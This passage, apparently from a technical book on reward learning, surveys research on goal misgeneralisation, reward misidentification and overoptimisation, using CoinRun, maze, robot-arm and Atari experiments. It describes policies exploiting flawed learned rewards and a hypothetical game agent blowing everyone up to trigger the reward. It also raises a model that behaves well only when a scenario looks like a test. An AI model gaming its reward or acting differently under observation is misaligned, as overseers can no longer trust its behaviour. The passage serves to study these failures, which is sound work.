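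In reward-model terms, the teachers' paths were curated examples, and they improved coverage. A reward learned from a short route can be correct about every tile on that route and still fail on a new grid where purple tiles are in the way.

### Literal and pedagogic interpretation

If people choose their demonstrations to teach, a robot that knows this could in principle learn even more from them. A path that avoids purple would then be strong evidence that purple is dangerous, since a helpful teacher would have stepped on it if it were safe. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching.

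They use four terms. A *literal human* pursues the reward directly, and a *literal robot* infers the reward assuming that the human is literal. A *pedagogic human* chooses behaviour to inform a literal robot, and a *pedagogic robot* assumes that the human is pedagogic. The algorithm that Ho and colleagues tested was a literal robot.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and must learn whether walking on grass is too. A literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement if grass is allowed, and takes the pavement if it is forbidden. A pedagogic human always takes the grass when it is allowed, to signal that it is.

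Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. The literal robot assumes this happens half the time if grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden, so it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1 in 3. The pedagogic robot assumes a teacher would have used the grass if she could, so it lowers the probability to zero. If the human was literal and grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden. If the human was pedagogic and the robot is literal, the robot correctly concludes that grass is probably forbidden but is less confident than it should be.

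The score for each combination in the table is the squared difference between the robot's probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if forbidden), averaged over both cases. Lower scores are better.

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.25 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff. Write $H_0$ and $R_0$ for the literal human and robot, $H_1$ and $R_1$ for the pedagogic ones, and $U$ for the payoff, where higher is better. The proof takes three steps:

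1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$: $R_1$ is by definition the best response to $H_1$, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic human.
2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$: $H_1$ is an improvement on $H_0$ for someone facing $R_0$, so the literal robot does at least as well with the pedagogic human as with the literal one.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$: $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so the pedagogic robot cannot do better than the literal one with a literal human.

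Steps 2 and 3 together imply that when the robot makes the wrong assumption about the human, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

The proof assumes little about the human. She does not have to teach optimally, and she can be irrational in any way, as long as she teaches the literal robot at least as well as she would by ignoring it. The proof assumes much more about the robot, which has to respond perfectly to the kind of human it expects. In practice, its model of that kind of human has to be accurate. The result also allows the two robots to do equally well. If only the robot's top guess about the grass counts, both are right every time with a pedagogic human and 75% of the time with a literal one.

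The proof also doesn't settle which robot to build, because it ranks two mistakes without accounting for how likely each is. Based on the squared errors in the table, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of the people it learns from are pedagogic. A designer who is confident that the demonstrators are teaching therefore still has a theoretical reason to build a pedagogic robot.

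### The test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested this on the tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. They took their models of humans and robots from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). The pedagogic human in these models earns the usual points for each step, plus a bonus in proportion to how much the step raises the literal robot's belief in the true reward. This human therefore balances teaching against the penalty for dangerous tiles. Milli and Dragan counted how often each robot's top guess among the eight rewards was correct.

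As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But with people who were showing the task, the pedagogic robot also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal robot. By the first inequality, it should have done at least as well. It did do better than the literal robot when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers didn't behave as the model assumed.

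They hypothesize that people vary, and that some of those asked to teach were partly or wholly literal. The literal model fit better than the pedagogic one for 89.7% of the people who were doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those who were demonstrating it. They then simulated a population in which only 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogic model. The pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

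They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two kinds of behaviour from step to step. An even mixture fitted the showing group best. Even a mixture with only 1% of one model fitted far better than the other model alone, probably because a single step that a model gives almost no probability makes the whole path almost impossible under that model. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when all the simulated people mixed evenly, but only 90% of the time when each had a mixture estimated from a real person.

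Variation therefore accounts for about ten percentage points. Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this is not enough to explain the result, since a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. Their test covered only one grid, fewer than 60 people and one set of model parameters, which Ho and colleagues had chosen because the resulting paths looked like people's. The test is good evidence that this pedagogic robot was fragile, but weaker evidence about pedagogic robots in general.

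### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried the obvious repair, a better model of the human. They gave the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's paths much more accurately, but the robot did no better. They explain that predicting behaviour and inferring a reward from it are different tasks, and give a small example in which the better predictor is worse at inference.

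There are two possible rewards, A and B, and three possible paths. The data contain nine demonstrations:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times people with reward A took it | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times people with reward B took it | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability under B, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability under B, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both models give the three paths probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 under reward A. Under reward B, model 1 matches people's actual frequencies and model 2 has them backwards, so model 1 makes the nine demonstrations four times as probable. For inference, though, only path 2 matters, because paths 1 and 3 each point to one reward under either model. On seeing path 2, a robot with model 1 considers A and B equally likely, while one with model 2 favours B by 2 to 1. Of the three people who took path 2, two had reward B. The probability of naming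 the right reward for all three is $(1/2)^3$, or 0.125, under model 1 and $(1/3)(2/3)^2$, or about 0.148, under model 2. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but their own data give 2.)

This example depends on a mistaken prior. The robot treats A and B as equally common, although six of the nine demonstrations came from people with reward B, and model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With the correct prior, model 1 does better, 0.148 to 0.128. A mistaken prior cannot explain what went wrong in the tile experiment, because everyone there demonstrated all eight rewards and a uniform prior was right.

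A more general reason comes from Bayes' rule. If $m(j \mid R)$ is the model's probability of path $j$ under reward $R$, the robot's belief is

$$P(R \mid j) = \frac{m(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} m(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

and multiplying $m(j \mid R)$ by the same factor for every reward leaves it unchanged. Suppose people like to turn late, whichever colours are safe. A model that captures this habit predicts their paths better but gains nothing for inference. It can even be the better predictor overall while being slightly wrong about the steps that distinguish one reward from another. Milli and Dragan mention that one could fit the model directly for inference, but the optimisation is harder because every candidate reward appears in the denominator.

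### Telling observers that they are being taught

Ho and colleagues also had human observers each watch one of the 464 recorded tile paths and judge whether each of the three colours was safe. They told some observers, but not others, that their partner was deliberately showing them the colours. They did this regardless of whether the partner really had been, so some observers believed they were being taught when they were not. They first reported the results in 2018 and analysed them further in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020).

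Paths from people who were showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling observers that their partner was teaching multiplied the odds by only 1.14. This effect was similar whether or not the path was made to teach, so there is no sign here that people did worse when they wrongly believed they were being taught. They did become more confident, by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as a real teaching path added. Human observers seem to have revised their judgements far more cautiously than the pedagogic robot in the grass example.

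The difference between the two effects was even larger in a second task. Eighty people demonstrated whether green "jumper" tiles usually or only occasionally carried the marker over the next square, and 320 others watched. The odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the demonstrator was trying to teach, but telling observers about the teaching made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation could add little because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations were so clear.

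Whether a demonstration is meant to teach matters more for some learners. *Communication in Action* reanalyses an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult placed a magnetic block on some paperclips while tidying up. Some children saw the adult do this apparently by accident, others saw the adult do it on purpose, and others heard the adult say "Look, watch this" first. All of them then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds whom the adult had addressed explored these blocks more and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them. They had apparently taken the demonstration as a lesson about all blocks of that kind, which was reasonable but led them to the wrong conclusion about the blocks they were given.

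A robot can start out unsure whether a person is teaching. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer of this kind, which infers the demonstrator's intention together with the reward. It learned more from showing than from doing, and assigned a higher probability of teaching to people who were teaching. A literal observer and one that always assumed teaching also learned more from showing, so the advantage of a good demonstration did not depend on recognising it as teaching. An unsure observer is less likely to make the mistake in the grass example, but it still relies on a model of how people teach, and a model of that kind failed in Milli and Dragan's test.

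Ouyang and Frank's learner did better when it assumed that people were teaching it text patterns, but it had two advantages over the pedagogic robot. Everyone who wrote strings for it had been asked to teach. Its model of a teacher also chose among sets of strings that people had written for the three candidate patterns, so it didn't rely on assumptions about what human teaching looks like. Even so, the benefit of assuming teaching disappeared when the modelled teacher was only weakly selective, with an exponent of 1. Collecting people's lessons for every candidate rule is practical for three text patterns but hard to imagine for the rewards that a language model might learn.

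Milli and Dragan suggest working on the human side instead, by building robots that are easier to teach. This advice suits Bradley-Terry reward models, which are literal learners. A teacher can help one by choosing pairs that separate the candidate criteria, just as the detours across orange and purple tiles helped an algorithm that knew nothing about teaching. Suppose a designer built in the assumption that a helpful teacher had picked every pair, then trained the model on a random sample of the policy's answers. If no preference in the sample depended on whether an answer admits uncertainty, the model could infer that admitting uncertainty does not matter, because a teacher would have included a pair about it. A literal model would not have learned whether it matters, and a few more pairs could teach it.

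## CoinRun and robot tasks: examples that fit two goals at once

A path that never touches a purple tile fits both "purple is safe" and "purple is dangerous". A teacher who notices this can add an example that takes a detour around the purple tiles. In larger training sets, two goals may fit every example without anyone noticing. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers rewarded exactly the behaviour they wanted but got a policy that did something else.

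### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on 100,000 computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A policy therefore earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the policies still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

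Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one training rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

The game gave reward only for getting the coin, so the reward in this experiment was the true one. The experiment used no reward model, so it concerns the goal a policy learns. But the cause is the same underspecification that made it impossible to tell correctness from length in the two-weight example.

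Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of policies with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving it in 2% of them, about 2,000 levels, greatly reduced how often the policy ran past it, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but changed the range of positions instead. Policies trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere.

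A maze task needed more variation than CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear in larger regions around the corner. This helped, but the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So the 2% from CoinRun isn't a general rule for how many separating examples a training set needs.

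In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then made the policy choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour was no better a guide than shape in the training levels, so the preference must have come from the learning procedure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such outcomes as a problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from a description of its training. It compares agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

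In CoinRun, the closest thing to a learned reward was the *critic*, a part of the training system that estimates future reward. Another part, the *actor*, picks the moves. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same training, so a developer who inspected the critic could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the actor.

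### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Someone who already suspects that a policy is running to the corner instead of to the cheese can create levels with the cheese somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that finds such levels without anyone naming the wrong goal in advance. The method uses *regret*, which is how far a policy's reward in a level falls short of the best possible reward there.

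Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops at any policy whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at the policy that always runs to the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that separate the two goals, $\beta$ the share of such levels after deployment, and $\varepsilon$ the shortfall allowed in training. Suppose that pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than $C$ in every separating level. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within that allowance pursues the wrong goal after deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ there. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $C = 0.8$, the loss exceeds 0.76. The theorem shows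 that this outcome is possible but does not estimate its probability.

Minimax-regret training replaces the fixed mix with an adversary that picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest. Against the corner policy, it would pick only mazes with the cheese somewhere else. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under this objective loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels:

1. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
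2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$, whatever levels the adversary picks.
3. The levels met after deployment are one of the mixes that the adversary could have picked.

In grid-world mazes, randomly sampling levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but they sometimes failed too. These methods don't always reach the policy that the theorem describes.

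The method needs a simulator that can produce the separating levels. It also needs the true reward in those levels, which a developer trying to learn the reward from examples doesn't have. Using the learned reward instead would not work if it had the same fault. If the reward model favours the corner, a policy that runs to the corner has no regret, so the adversary gains nothing by moving the cheese.

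*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an algorithm called ACE generalised correctly. ACE kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, but got no information about reward there. A learner can tell from such levels that two goals no longer match, but it can't tell from the levels alone which goal the designer wanted.

### Two rewards that explain the same choices

Shah and colleagues give a small example in which the reward itself is learned. Alice wants an assistant to book her flights, so she shows it two lists of flights and the flight she chose from each. The assistant looks for weights on price, stops and night flying that reproduce her choices. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to find +1, −5 and +2.

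| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list, chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First list | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First list | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second list, chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second list | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second list | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights put Alice's flight first in both lists, because she took the only non-stop flight each time. Suppose the next list has two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 4 and one by night at 8. The day and night flights score −4 and −11 under Alice's weights but 4 and 10 under the assistant's, so the assistant books the expensive night flight. If the training lists had included a choice like this, the assistant could not have kept those weights.

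### Robot arms that pass the test

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem in simulated robot tasks, using tens of thousands of preference pairs. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

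Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to label the pairs but hid from the learner. To get behaviour of varying quality, they took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. Comparing every recording with every other gave 780 pairs from 40 recordings, 7,140 from 120, and 52,326 from 324. They trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings, and trained a new policy on its scores. These are the results for the largest set, averaged over three runs:

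| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| True return of policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return of policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success rate with learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate with true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

Each reward model scored the poor policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward, so the poor performance was not caused by reinforcement learning failing to maximise the reward it was given.

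In the Feeding task, the spoon approached from the front in nearly all the recordings. This made the distance between spoon and mouth, which should be as small as possible, almost equivalent to the *signed* difference in their positions, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned the signed difference, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored better than feeding them.

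In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, but the reward model also received the speed of the joints, which was slightly correlated with reward in the training recordings. The reward model correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach. But when the new policy folded its arm and spun far faster than in any recording, the reward model gave it a high score because of the speed.

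Tien and colleagues varied several parts of the set-up:

- **Distractor features.** Performance in Reacher improved almost in proportion as they removed inputs that don't affect the true reward. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the position difference, which the reward model does need.
- **Label noise.** They simulated raters who sometimes choose the worse recording, give less weight to its earlier parts, or skip pairs in which both recordings are bad. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high while the trained policies got much worse. One reward model with an accuracy of 99.5% produced a worse policy than another, trained on fewer pairs, with 98.5%.
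- **Partial observation.** They hid the information about where the food was from a Feeding reward model. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the information. A policy that couldn't observe the food either, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.

(The 97% is much higher than the 60% in the table and comes from a separate comparison. Larger reward models generally did better on Feeding when they had all 52,326 pairs.)

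More pairs of the same kind helped in some tasks more than in others. In Feeding, success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, it never got above about 1% until the researchers gave the reward model an extra input for whether the robot had scratched the spot. In a fourth task, which mostly rewards a simulated animal for running forward, the reward model was roughly right with 7,140 pairs. Tien and colleagues say this is because the true reward is simple and depends almost entirely on one input. They chose their three main tasks because the fault appears in them, so the results show how the fault arises but not how common it is.

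Tien and colleagues also tried on-policy examples. After each round of training, they recorded the latest policy 10 times, labelled these recordings against one another and against the old ones, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's error on test pairs was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration and don't work out why it failed. This single result counts against the idea that labelling a policy's own behaviour will reliably fix the reward, though different amounts of training in each round might have changed it.

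### Choosing questions that separate the candidates

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to choose better preference questions about a fixed set of recordings. They built six small grid-world tasks with misleading clues. In three, the agent carried a glass of water that rippled when the agent moved and settled when it stopped. In recordings where the agent walked straight to the goal and stopped, still water was a sign of success. In the other three, the clue was position or colour. For example, the goal was usually in one place during training, or the key the agent had to fetch was usually yellow. Low-scoring recordings made up at most 10% of the set, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences and are therefore rare.

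Their method, IMPEC, uses a reward model that keeps a probability distribution over its own weights. It draws 10 sets of weights, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_{10}$, which serve as candidate reward functions. Each candidate predicts where a new recording $\xi$ would rank among those that people have already put in order. IMPEC then asks about the recording with the highest *information gain*:

$$I(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P(k \mid \theta_i,\xi)\,\log\frac{P(k \mid \theta_i,\xi)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(k \mid \theta_j,\xi)}$$

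Here $k$ is a possible rank and $M$ is the number of candidates. Suppose five candidates assign probability 1 to a recording being at the top, and the other five assign probability 1 to it being at the bottom. Every term is then $\log 2$, and the answer provides one bit of information. If all ten assign probability 1 to the same rank, the gain is zero. It is also zero if each assigns equal probability to the top and the bottom, because the answer would not favour any candidate over another.

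A recording in which the agent stands still halfway to the goal would score well on this measure, because it ranks high under "keep the water still" and low under "reach the goal". Once a person has ranked a recording, IMPEC derives a preference between it and every other recording in the ordered list, so a few answers produce many pairs.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than randomly chosen pairs on all six tasks. On the task with lava to avoid, it scored 17.7, compared with 8.7 for random pairs. The gap was small on two tasks. With only five runs each, one difference was clear (p = 0.01) and three others were borderline (p between 0.08 and 0.10). The methods differed in how often a run ended with the wrong goal. In a larger comparison, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with random pairs.

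Choosing individual pairs by information gain, without the ordered list, also failed 6 times in 25. The ordered list with randomly chosen recordings failed 4 times. These differences are too small to show which part of the method matters, but they don't suggest that a good measure of uncertainty is enough by itself.

Chen and colleagues also gave the random method more data. It needed 10 times as many pairs as IMPEC to produce equally consistent results. If the questions IMPEC uses for ranking are included, the random method needed five times as many answers.

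### A rescue game

IMPEC can only use queries about existing recordings, and sometimes none of them distinguishes between the goals. In a hypothetical video game, people enter from the left and the player must get them off the right side of the screen before they die. One button makes the person in front drill through an obstacle. Another makes that person explode, which kills everyone nearby and brings up a large yellow frowning face. Each time someone escapes, a yellow score bar at the top of the screen grows.

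A skilled player records some games and marks each escape. A classifier learns to recognise the marked moments, and its output becomes the reward. On held-out recordings, it finds almost every escape and raises few false alarms. But a policy trained on this reward blows everyone up, because the classifier had learned to detect new yellow around the score bar, and blowing everyone up brings up a frowning face that covers that area in yellow.

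Held-out accuracy could not have revealed this, just as it could not reveal a preference for length when the better answers were also longer. The test recordings came from the same player, who never set off an explosion, and the bar grew during every escape in them. The policy isn't limited to such frames, and it is optimized to reach whichever of the game's possible frames the classifier scores highest.

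The developer might notice that the policy's high-scoring frames look nothing like the player's. That is a good reason to ask a person about them, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong, because a policy that found a better way to rescue people would also produce unfamiliar frames.

Labeling the explosions as failures would stop this exploit, but it would not teach the classifier that the escape matters and the bar doesn't, because in this game the bar always grows when someone escapes and never otherwise. Labeling more on-policy examples would not help. A teacher could teach the difference by editing frames, removing the bar's growth from some escapes and adding it to frames where nobody escapes. This would make little difference in the original game, where the bar is accurate, but it would matter in a version that hides the bar or one in which the policy finds a way to change the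 bar directly.

### Broadening the training set

One response is to broaden the training set before anything goes wrong. Adding examples that separate the two goals can take little effort compared with the harm from the failures they prevent, as the 2% of levels in CoinRun suggests. A designer can add kinds of decision that ordinary chat data might not contain, such as a scenario in which an AI system could avoid human oversight. The designer can also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as topic, length and setting, so that none of them happens to correlate with good behaviour.

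The main difficulty is that the designer must already know which goals need separating. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in many ways, which taught the policy to get past obstacles, but the coin's position never changed. Shah and colleagues describe anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before deployment as a core difficulty, and point out that people often fail at this even with image classifiers. One system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Only a designer who anticipated this problem would know to add photographs of harmless lesions with rulers, although adding them would be easy.

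Added examples can also introduce a new coincidental pattern. If every scenario about avoiding oversight looks artificial, "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" both fit the training data. More varied scenarios help only if they don't share some other sign that they are tests.

Shah and colleagues discuss an approach that requires less foresight from the designer, in which a system keeps many functions that fit the training data and asks a person whenever they disagree. A system that requires all the functions to agree may ask too often, and one that averages them depends heavily on the initial probability it assigns to each. The approach also needs at least one function that has learned the intended goal. In the rescue game, ten classifiers that all respond to yellow near the score bar would all label the frowning face a success, so the system would not ask anyone about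 it.

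## Atari and simulated robots: rewards learned from an agent's own clips

In the rescue game, a person who saw the policy's first explosions could have marked them as failures and stopped the exploit early. That requires someone to watch the policy while it trains. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made this part of training by having people compare short clips of the agent's current behavior. The resulting reward models could guide the agents whose clips people had judged, but some failed when researchers used them to train a new agent.

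### The comparison loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system took pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
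3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and its new scores went back to the agent.

The reward model $\hat r$ scores each moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the totals. For clips $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

so a comparison leaves open which moment made a clip better. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of any choice between 5% and 95%, and limits the damage from a careless answer.

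The first clips came from an untrained policy. The rate of questions about clips then fell, roughly halving each time the agent's training time doubled. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start while letting it adapt as the agent reached new situations.

In eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but on the racing game Enduro it beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make.

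### Labels that come too early

Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. For this test they used a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward, so there was no rater error. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

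Their explanation is that the situations an agent meets change as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early clips captures just part of the true reward. They don't analyse the Pong clips, but the early comparisons may have contained many misses and few winning shots, because a beginner misses the ball constantly and hardly ever wins a point. An agent trained on a reward learned from them would stop missing, but would then have little reason to prefer a win to another rally.

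Christiano and colleagues conclude that people generally need to give feedback throughout training. In the Pong case, the reward model was reliable for a beginner's play but stopped being reliable as the agent improved.

### Frozen rewards and new agents

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the loop to nine games and began by having the agent imitate a human player. The longest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

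No new agent did significantly better than the original ones, although each had a fully trained reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found behaviour that sharply raised the predicted reward while lowering the game score, which is overoptimisation. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model this way only when it was frozen. During ordinary training, the judge could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's clips.

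The frozen models were trained on a more varied set of comparisons than the Pong model, drawn from every stage of an agent's progress. Those comparisons corrected the mistakes that the first agent ran into, but a second agent can learn in a different order and find other mistakes.

Clips from outside the policy helped in the same three games. For each clip the judge compared at the start, the system added a pair that marked a clip of the human player as better, which made 1,000 extra pairs on the longest schedule. In Private Eye, adding ordinary comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse unless these extra pairs were included. The extra pairs hurt performance in Breakout, where the human player never tunnelled through the wall of bricks to bounce the ball behind it.

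### When a reward model follows its agent

The Pong reward model lacked examples of skilled play. A reward model trained on clips from an improving agent can instead have too few examples of clumsy play, and a new agent usually starts out clumsy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the agent that supplies the clips the *sampler* and a new agent trained on the frozen reward the *relearner*. A *relearning failure* occurs when the sampler does well but the relearner does badly.

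They argue that a method with this fault uses the reward model as an aid to learning a policy and does not really learn a reward function. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants the sampler, but not to someone who later wants to train a better algorithm on the same reward.

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward and loses some for using force. A simulated judge made 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million steps in one setting and 8 million in another. In each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each model. The samplers with more training earned more true reward, but the relearners trained on their reward models earned less.

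With 8 million steps, the clips were concentrated in behaviour with high true reward, while with 1 million they covered the range of true reward more evenly. To see why, take a made-up example in which the robot needs 800,000 steps to learn to run well, and training includes 50 evenly spaced rounds that each compare 40 new pairs of clips. With 1 million steps in total, 40 of the rounds take place before the robot runs well, and they provide 1,600 comparisons of clumsy movement. With 8 million, only 5 rounds take place before then, and they provide 200 such comparisons.

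McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the reward model overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to a robot that can't run yet. A direct test would be to add comparisons of clumsy movement to the 8-million-step dataset and check whether the relearners recover.

The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid world, where training the sampler for longer didn't noticeably harm the relearners. The learned reward did move further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by a distance that ignores some differences that don't affect the best policy. McKinney and colleagues suggest that partial failure is unlikely in such a small world, because the sampler either finds the best policy or explores too little to learn anything useful.

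A second grid had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, with reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the reward model had few examples from the outer room and gave some squares in it high scores by accident. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' results hardly changed, so an evaluation of the samplers alone would have missed the improvement.

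Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes on squares they have no data about. If their errors were independent and equally large, averaging five networks would reduce the typical error to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of a single network's. Averaging would not help if all five made the same mistake. McKinney and colleagues warn that fixes found in such simple tasks may not work in larger ones, and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

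### Rewards fitted to an expert's behaviour

An expert's behaviour is an even narrower source of examples. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) recorded expert policies and trained reward models to predict the true reward at each step. Using the true reward removes rater error and the need to infer rewards from comparisons.

In one grid world, the agent earns 1 point when it reaches and covers a goal block, which may be in either of two corners. The reward model instead learned to give 1 point when no goal block was visible. The two rules agree throughout the expert's recordings, because the only block disappears from view when the agent stands on it. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by editing the images:

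| Edited scene | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent on one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent on one | 1 | negative |

The wrong rule still ranked behaviour well enough to train good policies, even in a new world with a goal block in each corner. There, the learned reward was slightly below zero until the agent covered a block and then rose to about zero, so reaching a block was still worthwhile. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward model would fail if the world contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

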